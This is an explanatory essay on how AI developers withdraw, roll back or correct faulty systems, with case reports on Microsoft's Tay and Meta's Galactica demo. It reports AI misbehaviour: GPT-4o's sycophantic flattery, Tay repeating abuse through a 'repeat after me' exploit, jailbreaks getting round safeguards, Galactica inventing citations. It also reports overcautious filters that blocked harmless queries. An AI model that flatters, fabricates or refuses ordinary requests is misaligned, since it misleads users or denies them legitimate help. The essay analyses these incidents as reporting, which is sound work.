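# Withdrawing AI systems after incidents, from Tay and Galactica to correction in place

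## What it means to withdraw, roll back or correct an AI system

Companies often discover faults in their AI systems only after the public starts using them. A chatbot may insult its users, invent facts about living people, or agree with whatever anyone types. The company can then withdraw the system, or leave it running and try to change how it behaves. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, and Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after about three days in 2022. Since then, developers have more often kept faulty systems online while correcting them.

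The shift from withdrawing AI systems to correcting them in place may show growing skill, since a company that leaves a misbehaving model available to millions of people while it works on a correction presumably trusts the correction. Whether the shift does show skill depends on what the company changed and what exactly it is confident about, and both vary a great deal from case to case.

### Four responses to a fault

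Take an imaginary cooking assistant: a chatbot that suggests recipes, answers questions and identifies plants from photographs.

Withdrawal means ending access to a whole AI system because of how it behaved, with or without a plan to bring it back. For example, if a company's AI assistant starts recommending poisonous mushrooms and the company closes the app and the website that evening, it has withdrawn the assistant. Newspapers often call this a takedown.

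A rollback replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one while the product stays available. For example, if Tuesday's update makes an assistant give careless advice about undercooked chicken, the company can restore Monday's version on Wednesday.

Feature suspension means switching off one function while the rest of the product keeps running. For example, if an assistant mistakes foxglove for comfrey in a photograph, the company might disable photo uploads but still let people ask for recipes.

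Correction in place means changing a system's behaviour while people continue to use it. For example, if a cooking assistant keeps suggesting far too much salt in soup, the company adds an instruction about salt, and the next person to ask gets a recipe with less.

Real incidents do not always fit a single category. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night, which was a correction in place, and began a rollback on the Monday. Partial removals are harder to classify. After the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had fabricated news stories about her, Google removed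 Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. VentureBeat reported that Gemma remained available through its API, the interface by which other companies' software sends requests to a model, so the removal was closer to a feature suspension than to a withdrawal.

Specialists list more than four possible responses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes isolating the servers that run a model and freezing the systems that retrain it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) arranges the options on a scale from blocking single users to destroying the model. Most options on such lists are much less drastic than ending access for everyone.

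Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines some of these terms differently. "Withdrawal" covers measures to keep a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" covers taking back or disabling a system that deployers already have. Under these definitions, pulling a chatbot that a business is already running is closer to a recall.

### Where a change takes effect

When a person types a question into a chatbot, the app or website first applies its own limits and settings. A filter, a separate program, may inspect the message and block it. The product then places the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, ahead of the message. The model computes a reply to both using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Another filter may check the reply before it appears on the screen. A developer can intervene at any of these points, and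 deeper interventions usually take longer.

Product limits include caps on how many messages a person can send, forced restarts of long conversations, and default settings. They leave the model itself unchanged, so within those limits it behaves as it did before. A developer can change a limit about as fast as it can ship an ordinary software update, though deciding to may take much longer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool Claude Code on 4 March 2026 because the tool sometimes seemed to freeze. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

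A crude filter, such as a list of banned words, can be set up in an afternoon, but a precise one takes weeks. Many current filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that learn from examples to recognise a type of request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifier to catch almost every biology question and pass it to a weaker model, because it could not yet separate the dangerous questions from the harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still catches some harmless ones. Changing the filter does not alter the model behind it, so a request that gets past every filter reaches the same model as before. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)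 explains that Fable 5 shares this underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released with fewer safeguards to a small group of security partners.

Changing the system prompt is the quickest way to affect what the model writes, because it only requires editing text. OpenAI did this overnight in the GPT-4o case. The change leaves the weights as they were and does not affect products that use the model without that prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page of its technical documentation, notes that updates to the prompt in the Claude apps do not apply to the API, so a company that has built its own product on Claude does not receive them. Prompt edits can also make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader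 set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text, changes the model's weights. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them by several criteria, called reward signals, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks, and each needed new post-training and a new round of tests. The interval between releases is only a rough guide to how long a correction takes, and a single urgent one might go faster.

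Post-training leaves much of what a model knows in place. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. Models pick up most of their core knowledge earlier, while learning to predict text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods meant to suppress particular abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as useful but hard to make robust.

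To rebuild a model's weights from scratch, a developer has to train a new base model, which is the model before post-training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this takes months. A rollback also replaces the weights, but OpenAI finished its GPT-4o rollback in around 24 hours because the older weights already existed. A rollback also brings back any faults the older version had.

A harmless fault in OpenAI's models shows how the layers interact. From late 2025 the models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, more with each generation. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality setting in ChatGPT that produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A reward signal for the Nerdy style had scored answers with creature words more highly, and the habit had spread to replies without the setting. OpenAI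 changed the product by retiring the Nerdy option, and changed post-training by removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. But its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and the habit reappeared in it. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool. This suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and bring the habit back.

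### Models on the developer's computers and models on everyone else's

Most of these options depend on the developer hosting the model, which means running it on computers the developer controls while users send it requests. The host can then monitor use, restrict or cut off users, update the safeguards or close the service, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out. It can apply these measures to all users at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

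Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers can examine these models, and users can adapt them and keep private data on their own machines. But a developer cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, which host software and models.

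Those sites can also delete copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier for casual users. Deletion does little to stop a determined person who has a copy or knows someone who does. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update but not the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

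Correction in place fails for the same reason. The weights are the only layer that a download must include. Whoever runs the copy sets the limits, writes the system prompt and can switch off any filter that came with it. They can also remove the safeguards added in post-training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own data. The developer can publish better weights but can't make anyone use them.

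This limits which cases can show how far developers trust their corrections. Leaving an open-weight model available after an incident reveals little, because removing it would not have recovered the copies already made. A decision to keep a hosted model running reveals more, because the developer could have shut it down. Even then, a shutdown only prevents future use. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulated it. Closing the user's account or shutting down the whole model would not get the design back.

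### Four things that confidence can mean

If the makers of the cooking assistant leave it online after the complaints about salt and announce that they have corrected it, they might be confident of different things.

The least demanding kind of confidence is that developers can stop a given fault quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's new prompt reduced much of the harm overnight, and the rollback took about a day more. Developers can have this confidence without understanding the cause, and OpenAI was still investigating why the update had gone wrong after removing it. O'Brien and colleagues call this containment. They separate it from remediation, which means fixing the root of the problem and may require slow changes to the model.

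They might also believe that the correction will last, but it may not. OpenAI had found the cause of the goblin habit and removed it from training, yet the habit returned in a model that was already in development. Prompt edits look especially fragile because the fault stays in the weights and can reappear when someone rewrites the prompt or uses the model without it.

A correction can last and still fix only one fault, whereas ruling out similar faults requires confidence about a whole family of failures. A developer can therefore consistently be almost certain that a correction works and still expect related faults. The export controls on Fable 5 came after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the same announcement, it said that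 making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was "probably impossible" and that it expected people to find more.

The belief that is hardest to justify is that the model's underlying dispositions are sound. A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, including untested ones. Good behaviour in a finished product is weak evidence of sound dispositions, because filters and prompts may be producing it. Testing helps, but as OpenAI wrote after its sycophantic update, "Our evals [tests] won't catch everything." Before the launch, its standard tests had given good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, which might have settled the matter.

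A developer that can stop a fault by the next morning has a reason to keep its model online, even if it expects the fault to return and is unsure how the model is disposed to behave. A developer may also keep a model online without confidence in the model or in its own ability to stop the fault, because a shutdown would break products that customers have built on it.

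## Case report: Microsoft withdraws Tay, 2016

Tay was a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built it to study conversation and to entertain young people. They based it on XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had run in China since 2014, and trained it on public data and material from improvisational comedians. Anyone on Twitter could write to Tay, and its posts were public.

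### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft put Tay online on the morning of 23 March 2016 and advertised that it would improve as people talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within hours, users had got it to praise Hitler and swear about Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already a target of online harassment.

The easiest way to make Tay say something offensive was its "repeat after me" function. Tay would send back any words a user gave it after that phrase, as Walker (2016) explained in the magazine Reason, and people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan spread the trick. Tay could also comment on photographs. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) describe users sending it pictures chosen to produce remarks about Hitler.

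Some of Tay's offensive replies did not repeat users' words. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. The popular explanation was that Tay had learned to give these replies during the day from the people abusing it. Stephen Merity, a machine-learning researcher writing as Smerity, doubted this in *TayAndYou*. He traced one witty reply to an almost identical tweet from a month earlier, and argued that many of the worst replies were also near-copies of old posts. If so, the abuse was in the training data before launch, and Tay may have learned nothing from its conversations. Microsoft published few details of how Tay worked, so nobody outside the company can confirm which explanation is right.

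Tay posted more than 96,000 times in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 times a minute. Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 posts at the end of April, which may be lower because Microsoft had deleted some by then. At first, staff removed some of the most offensive tweets while Tay kept running. Several reporters suspected them of editing replies too, because Tay had begun giving different users nearly the same defence of gender equality. Microsoft then shut Tay down. The company spoke at first of "adjustments", which suggested a short pause, but by Friday 25 March it had taken the bot off Twitter for the foreseeable future, according to the BBC's *Tay*.

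### Peter Lee's statement

That Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology on the company's blog. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He also wrote that Microsoft had implemented a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay, and he took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

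Lee then said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent" that conflicted with the company's principles. Removing "repeat after me" would not have met this condition, since the next group of users would try something else and Lee was asking for confidence about a whole family of attacks. But anticipating attacks better than in March 2016 was not a high bar, and Lee gave no test or date for judging whether Microsoft had met the condition.

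The same statement argued that AI has to improve through use by many people, often in public. This is hard to reconcile with the condition. If developers learn how people will abuse a chatbot mainly by letting people use it, then a chatbot kept offline until its makers can anticipate abuse may never return. One way to avoid this would be to test it with a smaller or friendlier audience. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seems to have had something similar in mind when he told Quartz that September that one question Tay had raised was whether to launch on a public body of conversation or to "launch in a different corpus first and watch".

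### The accidental return

Tay came back on Wednesday 30 March at around 8 a.m. GMT, a week after its launch. At first it held conversations without repeating vile comments, according to Silicon Republic (2016). Then it posted that it was smoking kush, a kind of cannabis, in front of the police. Soon it was sending "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers (Meyer, 2016, *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*). Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* plausibly guessed that the message was an automatic reply to people who wrote too often, that Tay had sent it to itself, and that each copy triggered another. Microsoft stopped the bot and made the account private.

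A Microsoft spokesperson said that Tay had been "inadvertently activated" during testing and would stay offline while adjustments continued. The evidence that this was an accident comes mostly from Microsoft's own statement, but it would have been strange for the company to plan an unannounced relaunch hours before its annual developer conference.

The episode shows poor control over testing. Microsoft's researchers were working on a bot the company had withdrawn for safety reasons, and one mistake was enough to connect it to a live public account. It was a poor test of the repair, because Microsoft had not declared any repair finished and did not disclose which version was running or whether the new safeguards were switched on. The lack of racist posts is weak evidence, since the people who had attacked Tay the week before had little time to try again. If Business Insider guessed right,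 the loop was a fault in a safeguard against spam and had little to do with hate speech. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) nonetheless comes close to treating the episode as a test of the repair when it states that Microsoft launched a renewed version which behaved even worse.

Nadella said at the conference that day that Tay was "not up to this mark" and that Microsoft was "back to the drawing board", according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter*. The company never publicly relaunched Tay.

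### What Microsoft could have changed

Microsoft could have made some repairs easily. It could have deleted "repeat after me" and the photo comments in an ordinary software update. It could also have added a list of banned words. Merity thought such a list would have flagged most of the worst posts, and wondered why Tay seemed to lack even a filter for swearing. Tay already had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold. Microsoft could have written more, but only for subjects its staff thought of in advance.

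The harder repairs depend on why Tay produced abuse. If it learned the abuse from its users, Microsoft could have switched off the learning and restored the version from the morning of 23 March. If Merity is right, that version was already capable of the same replies, and Microsoft would have needed to clean the training data and retrain the bot.

Microsoft could not simply tell Tay how to behave, because Tay had no equivalent of the system prompt that OpenAI edited overnight in the GPT-4o case. Neff and Nagy describe a system that searched stored conversations and ranked possible answers, while Merity guessed that Tay used a neural network that read the previous tweet and generated a reply word by word. Neither design has an obvious place for an instruction such as "do not praise Hitler". Post-training on human ratings also came later.

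Experts at the time did not expect quick fixes either. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) doubted that anyone had the expertise to change a neural network instantly, even with a good understanding of what was causing the behaviour. Nadella told Quartz that if someone found a bias in Microsoft's image-recognition software, "we'll retrain it". But he called generating language a problem for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like understanding, and advised taking "baby steps".

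A cruder option was to have people check Tay's posts before they went out. Miller and colleagues argue that close human monitoring in the first 24 hours would have kept all the offensive posts from the public. At 100 posts a minute and ten seconds a post, this would have taken about 17 people working at once, which Microsoft could surely have afforded for a day. Microsoft could also have made Tay post less.

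The lack of good tools explains only part of the decision. Withdrawing Tay also disrupted very little. Nadella called it "a research project, not a product effort", and no business had built anything on it. A company in that position might pull a chatbot even if it thought it could repair it within a few weeks.

### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft kept XiaoIce running throughout. By 2016 it had 20 million registered users, mostly on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had held more than 10 billion conversations, according to developers' figures cited by Neff and Nagy. People chatted with it for fun, or turned to it after a break-up or losing a job. Neff and Nagy call its code functionally similar to Tay's and describe XiaoIce as "by all accounts more functional and socialized".

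To explain why the two bots fared so differently, Nadella pointed to the "social conversation" in China and to the concerted attack on Twitter. Neff and Nagy add that Chinese social networks are less public, which would give pranksters a smaller audience. These are reasonable guesses, but other differences could also explain the contrast. XiaoIce worked in another language and had been in service for well over a year before Tay's launch, so its developers had had time to find and fix problems. Microsoft does not seem to have lost faith in this kind of chatbot, since it withdrew Tay but went on developing XiaoIce, which it spun off into a separate company in July 2020.

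In December 2016 Microsoft tried again in English with Zo, a chatbot launched on the messaging app Kik and later brought to Facebook Messenger and other services. Most of Zo's conversations were private, so a bad reply usually reached one person or a small group. Microsoft also made Zo avoid contentious subjects, but critics complained that it did so clumsily and inconsistently. Zo would refuse to continue whenever a user mentioned the Middle East or the Quran, even in a friendly way, but would discuss Christianity.

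The restrictions did not always work. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare with a BuzzFeed News reporter, Zo called the Quran violent. Unlike with Tay, Microsoft kept the bot in service, and closed it in stages only in 2019. Zo looks like an early case of the later pattern, in which a company narrows what a chatbot will discuss, accepts some embarrassing failures and keeps it online. Zo's private setting probably made it easier to keep online, apart from any improvement in the technology.

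### Who was responsible

Lee's statement blamed a coordinated attack but also accepted full responsibility. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues coded 56 news stories from 13 Spanish and English-language outlets and found that 40% identified Twitter users as responsible, while 17% identified Microsoft. A third of the stories described Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed. Only 12% counted women or the ethnic and religious groups Tay had insulted among those harmed.

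Neff and Nagy found a similar sympathy for Tay among the public. They read 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different person, and saw two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the ugliness of its users, and others saw it as a threat, an early sign of technology slipping out of control. Neff and Nagy think both views are too simple. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that arises from people and a program acting through each other, so that no single party is its author. The term describes how "repeat after me" worked well. It is less useful for deciding who should have prevented the result, and Neff and Nagy explicitly set aside the question of how and why Tay became antisocial.

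Miller and colleagues argue that software that changes itself in response to the public is unpredictable by nature, so its developers carry a heavier burden of care than the makers of ordinary programs, and "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They want developers to control what such software learns from at first, and something like a university ethics board to review it before release. They also consider an obvious defence of Microsoft, that it shut Tay down very quickly, but reply that the shutdown was reactive and that it is unclear whether the tweets or the outcry about them prompted it.

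If, as they argue, a developer "cannot be confident about knowing how the system will behave", then Microsoft could never have justified the confidence that Lee's condition required, at least while Tay kept learning from strangers. I think this goes a little too far, because Lee asked only to anticipate abuse better than before. The argument also assumes that Tay learned from users live, which Merity thought might never have happened. A model trained on fixed, badly chosen data can be just as offensive, but its makers can test it before launch and expect those tests to remain informative.

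Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues take a position between the other two by separating responsibility from accountability. In their view, everyone who shaped Tay's behaviour shares responsibility for it, including the users, who should answer for their own messages. Only Microsoft has to account for what Tay posted, because it designed the bot and chose where to release it. This seems right, and it removes much of the apparent disagreement. Neff and Nagy mainly explain how the behaviour came about, while Miller and colleagues ask who had a duty to foresee it. Harassment on Twitter was notorious by 2016, so the malice of some users does little to excuse the company.

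Nadella later accepted most of this. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said Microsoft had to "foresee these attacks" and that making AI behave properly was "our accountability" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). By February 2023, the company was presenting Tay as a useful lesson. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, said the conclusion had never been "we should never do this again", and that years of work on AI principles had prepared Microsoft to launch its new Bing chatbot "with confidence" (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). Scott also expected the chatbot to make mistakes. When it did later that month, Microsoft corrected it while people continued to use it.

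## Case report: Meta withdraws the Galactica demo, 2022

Galactica was a family of language models that Meta built to help scientists keep up with the literature. The team behind it, Papers with Code, had started as a small company that matched machine-learning papers to their code, and Meta had bought it in 2019. On 15 November 2022 the team released a paper, the models and a public web demo. The team closed the demo two days later but left the models available.

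### A language model trained on papers

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five models with 125 million to 120 billion parameters (weights). The team trained the models on 106 billion tokens, or fragments of text. About 83% of the tokens came from 48 million scientific papers, and most of the rest from computer code, reference works and scientific databases. Other developers mostly trained on huge, loosely filtered collections of web pages. The team hoped a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better for science, and in some tests it did. When asked to write out well-known equations, the largest Galactica model got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

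Meta said Galactica could summarise papers, solve maths problems, write encyclopedia articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. It could also suggest citations. In the training data, the team put a special marker before and after each reference, so the model learned to write a title and an author's name after an opening marker. It generated titles the same way as any other text, without looking anything up, so it could produce a convincing title for a paper that didn't exist.

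The team tested this ability on 1,869 citations from real papers. Given the text before the citation, the largest model named the right paper 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search method in the comparison. A scientist who relied on the model would still have got the wrong paper almost two times in three, although some of the wrong answers may have been real and relevant papers. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a way of verifying what language models produce was "critical for production applications", and left it to future work.

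### Two days online

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was less cautious. On launch day he tweeted that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

Within hours, scientists were posting Galactica's mistakes. Its output credited real researchers with nonexistent papers and linked to nonexistent code, according to Vice. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that in every case he tried, the answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked it about their own fields and found that it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Others asked for absurd or offensive texts and got an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space and an account of the benefits of eating crushed glass.

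The demo also had a filter, which annoyed people by blocking legitimate queries. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that the demo returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". The filter did not stop other users from getting an article on the benefits of antisemitism.

The demo went offline early on Thursday 17 November and never came back. In a tweet that *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces, Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now".

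### What Meta withdrew

The same tweet said that the models were still available to researchers who wanted to study the work or reproduce its results. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took this to mean that researchers had to ask for access, but The Conversation wrote that anyone could still use the model's code. The Conversation seems to have been right, since a launch guide by the software company Weights & Biases says that people could install Galactica from GitHub and run it with about three lines of Python.

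People can still download Galactica. Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the Hugging Face page for the largest Galactica model, offers the weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. It warns that the model is "often prone to hallucination", or making things up. In July 2026 the page showed 701 downloads over the previous month.

Pausing the demo still ended access for most visitors, though a well-equipped laboratory lost very little. The largest model needs a server with several expensive graphics processors. The smallest would run on a laptop, but it named the right paper only 7.1% of the time in the citation test.

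Meta's main reason for the pause was more plausibly to protect casual users who might believe what they read than to stop fraudsters from mass-producing fake papers. Closing the demo would have been a poor way to stop a determined fraudster, who could download the weights. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, also described the aim as protecting users a year later, telling VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it".

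LeCun gave a different explanation in the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. He wrote that the team was so distraught by the reaction that it took the demo down itself, and that neither management nor the public relations staff had made the decision. Both explanations could be true. But Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, told Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that he was not sure he could discuss "the true reasons" and that they would shock people. Until those reasons are known, it is hard to tell how much the model's faults contributed to the withdrawal. None of the three has said that Meta tried to correct Galactica and failed.

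Meta was more careful when it released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, and required researchers to fill in a form to get the weights. When someone asked why, LeCun blamed the "vitriol" that had followed Galactica's open release. About a week later, somebody posted a download link for the weights on 4chan.

### Ross Taylor's account

Taylor gave his fullest public explanation of the launch in November 2023, in a statement that Willison (2023) quotes. Eight people had built Galactica, a team about a tenth the size of those working on other large language models at the time. They were overworked, he wrote, and "lost situational awareness" when they released a demo of a base model "without checks". They knew what critics were likely to say and had put four warnings about hallucination on the demo, but Taylor thought they should have known that the warnings would not be enough.

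The lack of post-training explains much of what visitors saw, because a base model continues whatever document it is given. If the document is titled "The benefits of eating crushed glass", the most likely continuation is an article listing benefits. Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse such a request or point out the false premise. Galactica's training data included worked examples of questions and answers, but they made up only about 0.3% of it, and Taylor and colleagues left further training on instructions for later.

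The demo was partly meant to make that later training possible. The team hoped to collect queries from the public and learn what scientists would ask, which would help them post-train the model for scientists. But this meant showing people the model before it had that training. Journalists and other visitors then asked about subjects far outside science, which Taylor called a "free goal".

He told Lambert that the team also wanted to be first. OpenAI had perhaps 200 people working mainly on language models, while Meta did not yet treat them as a priority. A demo "might be premature", but it seemed the quickest way for a tiny team to catch up.

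Taylor said the team had raised the demo's temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, to 0.7. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate, because a slightly unusual word that is harmless in a sentence turns a real title into a false one. The team could have lowered the temperature in minutes, perhaps only for citations. That would probably have meant fewer invented papers, though the model would still have made many mistakes.

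Taylor's phrase "without checks" is a little too harsh, because the demo had its filter. When Lambert suggested that a list of blocked words might have helped, Taylor replied that they had used one and that it had caused its own backlash. He also doubted that a better model or more post-training would have saved the demo. His doubt is convincing for the invented citations, which post-training does not reliably prevent, but less so for the crushed glass, because post-training is fairly good at stopping a model from praising something obviously dangerous.

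### Misuse or testing

LeCun defended Galactica by saying that people had judged it by the wrong standard. He compared it to a driving assistant, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), and in a comment under Gelman's post he called it "a super predictive keyboard" for scientists who would check what it wrote. He argued that asking it to praise antisemitism and then calling it a threat to society was like wanting to ban kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. He added that most of the critics had never tried it. When the demo closed, he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

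Gelman replied that Meta had put the demo online so that people would find its weaknesses, and that asking about crushed glass was a legitimate way to do that. He also pointed out that LeCun's launch tweet had promised a whole paper, much more than a predictive keyboard offers. Gelman is right on both points. LeCun's analogy is reasonable for an expert who uses Galactica to finish a sentence, but Meta had offered the demo to everyone and advertised it as able to write encyclopedia articles.

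The critics' best argument, made in The Conversation, was that Galactica's explanations were not much use to non-experts, who would already need to know a subject to check them. Anyone can tell that the history of bears in space is fiction, but few people would notice an error in an article about a protein. Black's larger fear, that Galactica would bring in an era of "deep scientific fakes", applied to every fluent language model, and closing one demo could do little about it.

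Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, make a broader case against using such models in science. They attribute the gap between Meta's promotion and the model's "abysmal" outputs to Galactica's technical design. They also argue that language models cannot produce strong abductions, meaning good hypotheses to explain a set of observations. They worry that models which organize scientific information will steer research and leave less room for lucky discoveries.

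The technical argument helps explain why Galactica failed, but not why Meta withdrew it, since other companies kept models with similar designs online. The claim about hypotheses is much broader, and Galactica is weak evidence for it, because a base model that a small team released in a hurry reveals little about what language models can do in general. The worry about lucky discoveries would apply even to a model that never invented a citation, perhaps more strongly, because scientists would rely on it more.

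### BlenderBot 3 stayed online

Meta had responded quite differently to another embarrassing demo three months earlier. On 5 August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet and talk about almost anything. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days the bot had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and given answers that seemed uncertain about whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Meta had warned in advance that the bot could "make rude or offensive comments", according to Fortune (2022).

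Meta kept the BlenderBot 3 chatbot online. In a note added to Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Pineau wrote that the offensive replies were "painful" to see but that public demos were important for building better chatbots. She reported that a quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages, and had flagged 0.11% of them, or roughly 290, as inappropriate. The original announcement had put the rate at 0.16%.

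These figures were probably too low, because people trying to make a chatbot say something vile have little reason to report it when they succeed. Meta later paid crowdworkers to review conversations that users had agreed to share. Xu, Ju and colleagues report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the bot gave inappropriate replies 0.6% of the time in ordinary conversations and up to 2.4% of the time in hostile ones. About 30% of participants were hostile. Even the lower rate is more than five times what Pineau had reported, though the two methods measure somewhat different things.

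The demo gave Meta the data it wanted. Users shared more than 353,000 conversations, which Xu and colleagues used to train an updated model, BlenderBot 3x, to produce more good replies and fewer bad ones. Reviewers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3%.

Pineau's argument for keeping BlenderBot 3 online would have applied equally well to Galactica, whose team also wanted to learn from the public. Meta is unlikely to have lost faith in public demos between August and November, so it probably treated the two differently because the demos themselves differed. BlenderBot 3 had more safeguards. It was open only to adults in the United States, who had to accept that it was for research and entertainment and promise not to provoke it. It also had safety classifiers and was designed to change the subject when a conversation became sensitive. Its worst replies were also easier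 to recognise, because most people can spot an antisemitic remark but can't tell a false reference from a real one without checking it.

### ChatGPT two weeks later

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after the Galactica demo closed. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts and presented them confidently. OpenAI acknowledged this in its launch announcement and said that fixing it was "challenging", according to VentureBeat, but it kept ChatGPT online. OpenAI therefore cannot have been relying on a quick fix. At most, it was confident that people would find ChatGPT useful despite the fault.

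Meta and OpenAI both warned users about invented facts, but they had promised different things, which probably better explains why only ChatGPT survived. Meta had presented Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, and an invented reference defeats the purpose of such a tool. ChatGPT was a general chatbot, and someone who wanted a birthday poem might never notice that it was bad at references. Pineau later said that the gap between what people expected of Galactica and what the research could deliver "was too big". She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models, which, if true, makes it even less likely that accuracy decided the outcome.

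Galactica and ChatGPT also had different first audiences. Galactica's included many scientists, who could catch mistakes in their own fields and had good reason to resent fake papers under their names. ChatGPT attracted a much wider public, many of whom had no particular expertise with which to test it.

OpenAI had also post-trained ChatGPT on human feedback, which made it better at following requests and more likely to refuse harmful ones. Taylor gives more credit to the chat format. In a conversation, a user can question a doubtful answer or ask for another, whereas Galactica's demo produced what looked like a finished article. The two explanations are hard to separate, because post-training does much to make a model pleasant to chat with.

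Taylor also blames Meta's reputation. He told Lambert that people still associated the company with the 2016 US election, and that a less controversial company was always going to start the boom in language models. LeCun also thought some critics were prejudiced against Meta. Reputation may well have made the reaction harsher, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta did not withdraw BlenderBot 3 when it was criticized.

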